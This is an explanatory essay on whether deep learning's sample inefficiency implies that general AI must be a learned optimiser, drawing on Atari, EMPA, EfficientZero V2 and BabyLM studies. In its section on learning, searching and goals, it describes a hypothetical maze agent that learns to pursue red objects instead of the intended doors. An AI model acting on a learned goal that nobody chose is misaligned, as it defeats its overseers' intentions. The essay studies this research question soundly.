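# Sample inefficiency in deep learning and whether general intelligence must be a learned optimiser

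## The argument that a general AI must be a learned optimiser

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most present-day AI, from image recognition to chatbots. It uses deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations that turn an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers called weights, and large networks have billions of them. Programmers choose a measure of error and let a procedure adjust the weights until the error is low, rather than setting each weight by hand.

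The procedure is nearly always some form of gradient descent. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) contains an example small enough to follow on paper. To find the square root of two, write down an error that is zero when the guess x is right, (x² − 2)², and start from any guess, say 1. The slope of the error at x is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 that comes to −4, so the error falls as x rises, and x should go up a little. With Flint's step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004, the one after it about 1.008, and after roughly 1,300 steps the guess settles at 1.41421356. A network trains in the same way, except that the computer measures the error on examples and works out a slope for every weight at once:

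w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L(w) for the error on a batch of examples, ∇L(w) for its slope and η for the step size. Each step uses only the local slope. This is the outer training process, and the weights normally stay fixed once it ends.

A programmer can train a network from random weights on the data of a single task. This produces a task-specific model, which carries nothing over to any other task. The alternative, now the usual one for language, is pretraining. The network first trains on a broad body of data, for instance by predicting the next word across a large collection of web pages and books, before anyone gives it a specific task.

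Sample efficiency is how little data or interaction a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, given what it already knew. Suppose a player must work out the rule of a card game, and each hand can rule out at most half of the remaining candidates. A player whose experience of other games leaves a thousand plausible rules needs about ten hands. One who has to consider a million needs about twenty, and one who starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is closer to knowing nothing, needs a thousand. All three may reason equally well, but they differ in their prior, which is whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data for the task. Without knowing the prior, one can infer almost nothing from a sample count about how good the learner is at learning.

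### From wasted data to a new optimiser

In 2020 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted a comment under Flint's essay in which he drew a conclusion about the form of general AI from the inefficiency of deep learning. By general AI (the usual abbreviation is AGI) he meant a system that matches or exceeds humans in the number and diversity of tasks it can do and in how well it does them. In steps, the argument runs:

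1. Deep learning is sample-inefficient. It needs far more data than a person to learn a task.
2. A model that trains on one task alone has to learn how the world works from that task's data, and the model for the next task has to learn it all over again.
3. So deep learning, applied separately to each task, cannot reach human performance on all of them.
4. So if general AI does come mainly from deep learning, deep learning must have produced a new optimising system, and that system is the general AI.

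Shah argues by elimination. The training process itself could be general, in which case people would run it afresh for every task, or it could produce something general. He rules out the first option because it would require too much data.

Suppose that learning how the world works takes W examples and that each of N tasks then takes a further t. Training a separate system for each task takes N(W + t) examples in all, while a single system that learns about the world once needs W + Nt. With invented figures of a million for W, a hundred for t and a thousand tasks, separate training takes about a billion examples and the single system takes 1.1 million. The "cannot" in step 3 therefore means "cannot in practice". Separate training might work with unlimited data for every task, but for most of what people do for a living, nobody has a million examples or could collect them.

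The argument also leaves open why networks need so much data, and the algebra suggests two possible reasons. They might repeat the learning that W measures, in which case it would be enough to do that learning once and keep the results in a large store of knowledge. Or t itself might be large, so that even a network with a good deal of knowledge about the world might need thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from five. Shared knowledge would not fix that. It would take a better way of learning than gradient descent, which makes the case for some new learning system inside the trained network much stronger. Shah's comment does not distinguish between the two reasons.

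He also gave an argument that does not depend on sample counts. The real world is complicated and noisy, so most economically useful tasks require a system that keeps correcting its course until it achieves the result. He thought people would probably find it easier to write an algorithm that finds such a system than to write the system themselves.

### The earlier version: gradient descent is too crude

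A year before, Shah had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 6 August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he argued from the simplicity of gradient descent. He said that learning probably requires a more deliberate and active process, and that gradient descent is not much cleverer than evolution. The only plausible route he had seen was for gradient descent to run for a time and produce a system with its own internal way of learning. That system could then learn better, and perhaps people would at some point switch gradient descent off altogether. As an example, he imagined a search over programs for playing noughts and crosses that eventually finds a program which itself searches through moves.

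The comment's argument concerns the waste of training many models, but Shah made a different argument in the interview. He claimed that because gradient descent is "so annoyingly slow and simple and inefficient", the best thing it can find for many tasks is a set of weights that does some optimising of its own. This limit would apply even when training a model for one task. Evidence that pretraining spares a model from relearning the world would therefore be relevant to the comment's argument but not to the interview's claim.

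Shah's precedent was evolution, a slow outer process that selects for reproduction and that produced humans, who work out for themselves how to get things done. He called it the only known process to have created general intelligence, and he expected a successful training run to resemble it, with a huge variety of tasks and a great deal of computation. He also favoured breadth because machine-learning systems generalise badly outside their training data, and a system trained broadly enough would seldom have to go beyond it.

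A single precedent is weak evidence. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw the same comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the paper that introduced the subject's vocabulary. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. The precedent fits Shah's picture well if evolution mostly built a good learner. But evolution may instead have packed the brain with knowledge about objects, causes and other people. In that case, much of what looks like fast human learning is an inherited prior, which the outer process supplied directly.

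Shah leaned towards the view that babies are good learners and doubted that they start with much built in. A month of looking around gives a baby far more data than the AI systems of the time received, and a child can also move, notice that space has three dimensions, push things and see what happens. But he called this one of his larger uncertainties and said that evidence that babies inherit a lot would make him expect general AI later. The same uncertainty affects any comparison of human and machine sample counts, because nobody knows how to count evolution's contribution.

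Shah put about 50% on general AI within two decades and 30–40% on its arriving in that time by roughly current techniques, by which he meant deep learning and gradient descent, possibly with reinforcement learning (training by reward). If it did arrive that way, he put 60–70% on its being a learned optimiser, which implies an 18–28% chance of both. When an interviewer observed that these figures assumed enough growth in computing power, he answered that he had no good reasons for believing in that growth and that perhaps he should lower them a bit. The 2020 comment concludes that a general AI "must" be a learned optimiser, but a year earlier Shah had left a chance of about one in three that deep learning would reach generality some other way.

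### What counts as an optimiser

Step 4 turns on the word "optimising", and people in this debate have used it in at least three senses.

The comment used Flint's sense of optimisation, which concerns behaviour. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies. A building site with its crew also qualifies, because if a wall is removed at night, the builders put it back the next day. A satellite does not qualify, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge. A network that identifies faces in pictures does not qualify either. Shah then said that an AI solves a task if adding the AI to the task's surroundings produces an optimising system whose target is the desired outcome. He defined general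 AI as a program that solves at least as wide a range of tasks as people do.

Under these definitions, any general AI is an optimiser. Step 4 adds only that deep learning produced the optimiser, rather than being the optimiser itself. Shah admitted that the definition was too broad, because an accounting program and its user would together qualify as an optimising system for correct accounts.

Hubinger and colleagues use "optimiser" in a much narrower sense. A system qualifies if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, and if it contains an explicit representation of that objective. A planning algorithm is one example. When the outer training process produces a network that meets this definition, they call the network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* being their opposite of *meta*); "learned optimiser"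 is the plainer and somewhat broader term. The system's results are irrelevant to the definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap runs no search, so it isn't an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers in general aren't optimisers either, although training has optimised them for low error.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained why it defines a learned optimiser by its internal workings, even though these are hard to observe. A network that pursues an objective by search and one that runs on a collection of heuristics (stored rules that map a kind of situation to a response) can behave identically throughout training. They may then behave very differently in new conditions, which was his concern. His host, Daniel Filan, objected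 that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, so a behavioural definition should make prediction easier. Hubinger agreed about the selection, but replied that when two networks behave alike, something other than behaviour must determine which one training produces, such as which is simpler, and that reasoning about simplicity requires describing the network's internal workings.

The post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* points out that humans don't seem to meet the narrow definition, because most of their optimising is implicit. Yet humans are the standard example of a learned optimiser, and the evolutionary precedent rests on them. Shah agreed with the post and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers in the sense of the 2019 paper. A reply to the post partly defended the older usage. Its writer suggested, with some uncertainty, that the models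 most worth worrying about probably do some search internally, at least to the extent that humans do.

Shah used the term "learned optimiser" more loosely. He wrote that he usually meant that "running the model parameters instantiates a computation that does 'reasoning'", and he did not define "reasoning". This explains how he could believe both that building general AI with deep learning implies a learned optimiser and that optimisers of the 2019 kind will probably not appear in practice. At least one later reader thought these views contradicted each other and wondered whether he had changed his mind.

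### A predictor with an interface

Another commenter exposed the vagueness with a counterexample. Suppose engineers train a very large model to predict real-world data, including text and other kinds of sensory input. They then build an interface that takes a description of a task and queries the model to work out what to do. The interface might be another trained network or be written by hand. Together, the two could perhaps match a human over a very wide range of tasks. Most of the intelligence would lie in the model, so it would be fair to say that general AI had come mainly from deep learning. But neither part is an optimiser on its own, since the model only makes predictions and the interface only queries it.

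Shah replied that he was talking about the whole system. He accepted that the example did not fit the 2019 paper's definition, but said it fit his own because the system as a whole reasons.

The reply keeps the conclusion true but weakens it considerably. If the optimiser can be the whole system, deep learning need not have produced one. It may have produced a predictor, which engineers then made into an optimiser with a few hundred lines of ordinary code. The example also answers the complaint in step 2 without appealing to optimisation, because the giant model learns how the world works once, in pretraining, and every later task draws on that knowledge. A critic of Shah can therefore accept that training a separate model for each task is hopeless and that general AI needs shared knowledge, and still deny that gradient descent must have built anything that optimises. To answer this critic,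 Shah needs the idea from the interview that stored knowledge and simple prediction will not be enough, and that some of the work has to happen when the system meets the task.

He might be right. To predict well enough what an engineer would write next, a model may have to do a fair amount of engineering. But this is a claim about what happens inside trained networks, and counting training examples can't establish it.

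### Learning, searching and having a goal

A good deal of the disagreement comes from letting one word stand for several abilities that can occur apart.

A system learns a task if examples or feedback make it better at the task, and it can do this without search. For example, a program that estimates a coin's chance of landing heads by reporting the proportion of heads so far becomes more accurate with more tosses, but it never compares courses of action. A language model also learns in this sense when it picks up a pattern from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed (in-context learning), whatever the mechanism turns out to be.

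Searching means considering possible answers or plans and choosing among them by some standard. A traditional chess program searches at every move but does not improve from one game to the next. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a chapter of the 2019 work, argues that search is useful in a world where most situations are new, because it lets a system adjust at once to the case in front of it. The boundary between search and other processes is not sharp, though. Hubinger and colleagues count every learning algorithm as a search through possible weights, but one could object that gradient descent follows the slope from its current weights and never compares two candidates.

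A system can search without having a goal of its own. A route planner, for example, searches for a way to a destination the driver has chosen. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes a hypothetical agent trained on mazes where it is rewarded for reaching a door and every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may skilfully make its way to the red objects, a destination nobody gave it. This possibility is what first made learned optimisers a safety topic. However, an agent could behave this way without search, since a stored rule of walking towards red things would produce the same behaviour in simple mazes. The paper assumes in a footnote that search is enough for a system to have coherent objectives, but says it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

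Shah claimed the least about goals. He noted in the comment that one learns little from his argument about what task the resulting system would optimise for, and that people might be able to point it at a new target by instructing it. He saw this as an advantage of his framing. He had been more specific in the interview, where he said he expected an inner optimiser made up of a mishmash of heuristics that pull in roughly one direction. He thought nobody could separate such a system into an objective and intelligence, just as nobody can do that with a person. Someone who accepts all four steps therefore accepts that the system would bring shared knowledge to new tasks and do something worth calling reasoning. Showing that it searches over plans would take further evidence, and showing that training gave it a goal nobody chose would take evidence of another kind.

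Existing systems can provide some of that evidence. When a deep-learning system performs a new task with little data, how much of the saving in data comes from knowledge stored during training, and how much from what the system works out during the task? If it works something out, is it comparing alternatives, and by whose standard?

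## Atari games: how much of the gap comes from starting with no knowledge

Much of the early evidence that deep learning needs far more data than people do came from Atari games. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published DQN, a deep network trained by reinforcement learning to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. It learned from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each available action, the network estimates how much reward will follow. Training moves that estimate towards the reward received plus the network's estimate of the reward from the next moment onward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN is model-free, meaning it does not predict what the game will do next. It reached human level or better on 29 of the 49 games.

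*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared DQN's experience with a person's. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play. The professional player who supplied the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had more than 450 times as much practice.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" used Frostbite as its main example. In this game, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo, and must get inside it before time runs out. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than a tenth of what a professional player did. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but they also learned slowly. One of them was below 3.5% after two hours, when random play gets about 1.5%, and had reached 46% after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors also tried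 the game, after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes, both had scored well above the professional's average of 4,335 points. This was an informal test with only two players, but no agent of the time learned nearly as fast.

A reviewer objected that DQN and people were doing different tasks, because people bring years of related experience to a new game and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people shouldn't either. DQN started from scratch for each game, with the same design but new weights, so it was in effect 49 task-specific models. In its 924 hours on Frostbite, DQN had to learn to see, learn that objects move and collide, and learn the rules of the game. We can't tell from the total how much of that time went on general knowledge and how much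 on the game itself. Researchers have tried to separate the two by taking knowledge away from people and by giving it to machines.

### Taking knowledge away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game where the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing its structure or shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

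| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
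| Textured empty space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the object cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

Knowing what a key is for helped a good deal. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 did. More general assumptions mattered more. Players struggled most when they could no longer tell which parts of the screen were objects, or assume that things that look alike behave alike. With all object cues gone, their movements became almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. The 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because many people gave up and the game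 had a limit of 30 minutes.

Dubey and colleagues point out that infants show the most useful assumptions earliest. Two-month-olds seem to expect objects to move as connected wholes, while the ability to quickly recognise particular objects appears at around 18 to 24 months. This order fits an inherited prior, but also Shah's view that babies are good learners.

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so the researchers tested one on a smaller game. They chose an agent with a built-in reward for curiosity because a standard agent was still far from finishing after 10 million steps. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference to the agent's performance. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked similar. This is probably because its network applied the same visual filters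 all over the screen, so even this agent started with the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

These results also give a rough estimate of how much visual knowledge helps. In a simple game about a robot and a princess, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers changed the textures to hide what things were, people needed 6,500 actions and the agent about as many as before, so the ratio fell to roughly 600. Masking all the object cues in the larger game slowed people by a factor of 11. If it slowed them as much in the robot game, the agent would still need over 100 times as many actions. Knowledge explains some of the remaining gap too, because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left and that a game has a goal. But the experiment doesn't support the idea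 that people without their visual knowledge learn as slowly as the agent.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people walked straight to the princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving knowledge to a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They built an agent called EMPA with built-in knowledge that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that objects may move, chase or flee, that things happen when they touch, and that the player wins or loses when certain objects run out. EMPA also doesn't have to learn to identify objects from pixels, because it receives a list of objects and their positions instead.

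EMPA uses Bayesian inference to work out which rules apply. Each hypothesis is a short program in a language for describing video games, and EMPA favours the programs that best predict what it has observed. To gather evidence, it plans how to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. To win, it uses the most probable program to simulate possible futures and searches through them, giving credit for subgoals reached.

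Three hundred people and several agents played 90 simple games, with every object shown as a coloured block so that players couldn't tell from its appearance what it was. The researchers measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player completed by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a later version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game modelled on *Zelda*, in which the player must find a key and avoid monsters, people and EMPA could finish all the levels within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

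The arithmetic of the card game in the previous section helps to explain the speed. With ten kinds of object, EMPA's language allows at least 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, but 125 observations that each halved the possibilities would be enough to single one out. Most people finished these games within 1,000 actions. The language also suited the test unusually well, because the games were written in it. Tsividis and colleagues say nobody knows how well the approach would work in a world that fits the agent's assumptions less closely.

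Knowledge of objects and rules was not enough by itself, even for EMPA. When the researchers kept EMPA's game language but replaced its planned exploration with occasional random actions, it failed badly on games where a player must do several things in the right order before seeing any result. It had the right hypotheses available but did not collect the evidence to choose between them. But planned exploration also depends on knowing about objects, so the experiment can't show how much of the success came from knowledge and how much from method.

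In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system and so is no evidence about deep learning's inefficiency. Another replied that it shows where human efficiency comes from, because a known kind of algorithm can match people once it has informative priors. The reply is relevant because the gap is between people and deep learning, and EMPA is evidence about people. But Tsividis and colleagues did not give DDQN the same objects and rules, so their results can't show whether gradient descent would make good use of such knowledge, let alone whether it could acquire it. They thought that systems with less built-in structure might do as well.

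### Learning inside a learned model

Deep-learning researchers have meanwhile made agents much faster without giving them knowledge of objects. One way is to have the agent learn a world model, a representation from which it can predict what follows from an action, and then use the model in place of some of the real play. EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, introduced, starts with random weights on each Atari game and works as follows:

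1. One network compresses what is on the screen into a list of numbers, called the state.
2. A second network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Two others suggest promising actions and estimate how much reward will follow from a given state.
3. Before each move, the agent picks up to eight actions and tries them out in the model, using 16 simulations. It drops the weaker candidates as it goes, spends the remaining simulations on the better ones and plays the winner.
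4. Gradient descent then adjusts the networks so that their predictions agree better with what the game actually did.
5. It also trains the network that suggests actions to agree with the result of the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions. This is amortised computation: the agent does the work once, in training, and can later produce a similar answer directly.
6. The agent keeps returning to stored moments of play and searching them again with its latest networks, so that old experience benefits from what it has learned since.

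A simulation scores a line of play by adding up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the state where it stops. For a line of three steps this is

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

where the r's are predicted rewards, V(s₃) is the estimate for the final state and γ, set at 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 1 and the final state is worth 5, the line scores about 5.95. The agent averages such scores over its simulations. A bad model would make them worthless, so for the first 40,000 training steps, and always for its most recent play, the agent learns the value of a state mainly from rewards it really received.

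The Dreamer agents train on sequences generated by their world models. DreamerV3's sequences are 15 steps long, and it learns from them much as it would from real play. It does not run a search before each move.

In both designs, programmers decided how the agent would use the model. They wrote EfficientZero V2's search, and gradient descent produced only the predictions and estimates the search uses, so the search is not a learned optimiser. This weakens Shah's suggestion that gradient descent is too crude to get far unless it finds an optimiser of its own, because engineers can provide one.

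Atari 100k, the usual test of such agents, allows 100,000 actions, or just under two hours of play, on each of 26 games. It scales scores so that random play is 0 and the human score is 1. The human score for Frostbite is 4,335 points, the same figure Lake and colleagues quote for the professional with about two hours of practice, so the agent and the person have had similar amounts of practice on this game.

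EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. The median is the better guide because the agent scored over 12 on this scale in both Breakout and Demon Attack, and those two games account for more than a third of the sum of all 26 scores.

In some games it still did far worse than the human player. In Private Eye, a detective game that requires long exploration, it scored about 100 points, compared with 25 for random play and 69,571 for the human player. In Seaquest it scored 1,974 against the human player's 42,055. It scored zero in Freeway, where the player earns points by getting a chicken across a busy road. Several older agents scored more than 20 there, and the human player scored about 30. In Frostbite it reached 1,136 points, about a quarter of the human player's score. That is still a large improvement on DQN, which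 got less than a tenth of the human player's score after 924 hours, even if the two tests did not use quite the same starting positions.

An agent can also get such results without a world model. The agent BBF doesn't plan ahead, but it uses a larger network and trains on its stored experience more often. It had a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92 in the same comparison, and it scored 2,385 points on Frostbite, more than EfficientZero V2.

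World models can also let an agent learn without practising in the real game, if it has recordings of others playing. The essay that started the discussion with Byrnes describes Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025. They trained a large video model on 2,500 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play, then trained the agent entirely inside that model. The agent was the first to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. The world model also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the keys and mouse movements.

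Dreamer 4 was efficient if we count only its own interaction with the game, since it needed none. But it trained on over two and a half times as many hours of recorded play as DQN spent playing each Atari game. Its result is good evidence that an agent can learn a difficult task from recordings of people playing, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from as little experience as a person does.

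### Whether imagined play counts as experience

Byrnes objects to using agents like these to show that the gap between people and machines is closing. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, in his account over 40 million games. If someone showed that it had needed only 100 of these to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that a person who replays a memory is mostly not attending to anything else, so replay takes time away from fresh experience, whereas an agent's replay is added to its fresh experience.

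According to its published settings, EfficientZero V2 updates its networks about once per action, using 256 stored moments each time, so on average it goes over each moment of play 256 times. That turns just under two hours of real play into about 470 hours of replay. If it also searches every replayed moment again with 16 imagined steps, it goes through about 7,600 hours of imagined play. DQN went over each frame about eight times, as Lake and colleagues note, which adds about 7,400 hours of replay to its 924 hours of real play. By this rough count, each agent processed about 8,000 hours of experience, though most of EfficientZero V2's was imagined.

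The objection therefore holds up well as a point about how brains and machines differ. A person who plays for two hours can't consciously review thousands of hours of imagined play by the next day. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run a great many unconscious simulations much faster than real time. Byrnes didn't find this plausible, and neither offered a measurement.

Shah's argument, however, concerns data that someone has to collect, which excludes imagined play. Imagined play can help the agent make better use of what it has already observed, but it adds no new information about the game. For a task where real trials are scarce and computing power is plentiful, two hours is the right figure for the data EfficientZero V2 uses. Byrnes accepts something close to this, since he calls such methods helpful and important when an engineer has plenty of computing power but strictly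 limited data.

### People and networks on the same trials

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared people with networks that used no replay or imagined experience. In their experiment, 207 people sorted pictures of bugs into good and bad, learning from feedback. The eight bugs were made from three features with two variants each. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. The researchers then trained a separate small network for each participant on that person's exact sequence of 240 trials, updating its weights once after every trial.

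People and networks made the same kinds of mistakes. Both tended to learn the simple rule first, which made them worse than chance on the exceptions for a while, and only some went on to learn the exceptions. The order of the trials also affected them in similar ways:

| When the exceptions appeared | People who had learned rule and exceptions by the final test | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| More often as training went on | 65% | 51% |
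| At a constant rate | 44% | 41% |
| Less often as training went on | 19% | 29% |

So plain gradient descent, starting from small random weights, can learn a task in about as many trials as people need. But this task was easy for the network. It received three ready-made numbers, one for each feature, while a person had to look at a picture and notice the wings and antennae. There are also only 256 ways to divide eight bugs into two groups, compared with EMPA's 10³⁷ possible games. The researchers also chose the network's learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match human accuracy, which accounts for some of the similarity in speed. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually did not depend on that choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

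In a second experiment, with 1,027 people, learners first learned to sort other bugs, some by a single feature and others by a combination of two. When exceptions were mixed in from the start, networks that had learned the single-feature rule did slightly worse on them, getting 71% right near the end of training against 74%. Their earlier training had taught them to ignore features that they now needed. People with the single-feature training also held on more strongly to simple rules, so their knowledge was wrong for the task, like that of the players who went straight to the princess.

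### How the gap divides

On many Atari games, missing knowledge can't have been the main reason DQN needed so much play. EfficientZero V2 also starts each game with random weights, yet it beats the human score on the typical game after about two hours of play. A better method, with far more computing for each second of play, closed most of a several-hundred-fold gap in the amount of play needed. The designers may have added some knowledge by tuning the agent's settings for good results on these benchmarks, but they did not tell it what a ladder or an enemy is.

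The remaining failures look more like a lack of knowledge. By the essay's count, the human score is still higher than that of every agent in the published comparison on nine of the 26 games, most of which require long exploration or offer few rewards along the way. A better method of learning from rewards is little use to an agent that hasn't found any. A person who sees a key and a door already knows to try the key in the door. Curiosity can partly replace such knowledge. Agent57, an agent with a built-in reward for novelty, eventually passed the standard human score on all 57 games of a larger Atari benchmark, but it needed vastly more than two hours of play.

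The first step of Shah's argument therefore needs qualifying, because deep learning without prior knowledge is not always sample-inefficient in the sense that matters to him. It can learn a small, fast game with frequent rewards from about as much real play as a person gets, and relearning everything for the next game takes only another two hours. But an Atari game involves little beyond what is on the screen. For most paid work, a system with no prior knowledge would have to learn about language, physical objects and other people's aims before starting on the job, and these results give no reason to think two hours would be enough for that.

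A machine with the missing knowledge would not necessarily learn like a person. Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving system's enormous training set is unfair, because the teenager has years of other experience. But he argues that no known general learning algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, books and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave about a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience, which is still far more than 30 hours.

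## Language: trillions of tokens against a child's hundred million words

On a typical Atari game, a network can match the human score after two hours of play. Language requires much more knowledge of the world, and the gap in data between networks and people looks far larger. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. That makes 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which they round up to 100 million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear or read 2,000 words an hour, and calculates a total of about 200 million by adulthood.

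Developers of language models count tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages slightly more than one token, so the two counts are close enough to compare. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. These models had roughly 75,000 to 200,000 times as much language as Patel's young adult. Patel puts the gap at nearly a million times, but that would require a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens, and the companies with the most capable models don't publish their figures.

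None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because the child and the model don't reach the same level of ability, and the child also learns from much more than words. Most 12-year-olds can't draft a contract or translate Portuguese, and the model uses part of its 15 trillion tokens to learn such things.

### What a child sees

A child usually hears the word "cup" with a cup in view. A model trained only on text has to work out what a cup is from the company the word keeps. In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much a child sees in four years:

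2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data as a large language model. Under the same assumptions, the ratio at age 12 is about 170.

The LessWrong essay that started the discussion with Byrnes reworked these figures. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes, which cuts the total by a factor of eight. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to the first. Over some 200 million waking seconds to age 12, that leaves about 300 terabytes. Text collections had grown to as much as 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes, so the child's advantage falls to about four times. It is about 15 times if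 one counts the information in the text, roughly 4 bits a token, rather than the 16 bits each token takes up on disk. The essay's author guessed that hearing, touch and the other senses might double the child's total.

Patel also estimated the total for all the senses at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 4 bits a token, the essay's figure for vision alone is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands because nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye teaches a child anything. For example, a child who looks at a wall for a minute receives many bits but learns very little.

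Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both reply that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet he says people blind from birth do just as well except at tasks that depend on sight. He says the same of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading probably take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no measurement, and signing is itself a full source of language.

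This reply is a convincing argument against the idea that human intelligence comes from the sheer volume of sensory data, but a weaker one against the idea that a child needs some contact with things as well as words. A blind child still picks up cups, drops them and hears them break, and these experiences may teach a great deal in few bits. Byrnes also points out that a fair count would have to include the images companies now use to train their models.

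### Training on a child's ration of words

A more direct comparison between people and networks is to give a network as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, invites teams to do this with either 100 million or 10 million words. A child hears 10 million words in the first two to five years. More than half of the text the organisers supplied was speech, including conversation, film subtitles and adults talking to children. The rest included children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles.

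The main tests in 2023 were:

- BLiMP, which presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability.
- GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, which test understanding, for instance by asking whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers first trained each model further on examples of the task.
- MSGS, which checks whether a model generalises from ambiguous examples by grammar or by superficial features such as the position of a word.

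Warstadt and colleagues compared the entries with Llama 2, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, which was trained on about 20,000 times as much text. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both contests for models trained on text alone.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall, with an extra grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
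| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best of the organisers' own small models | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

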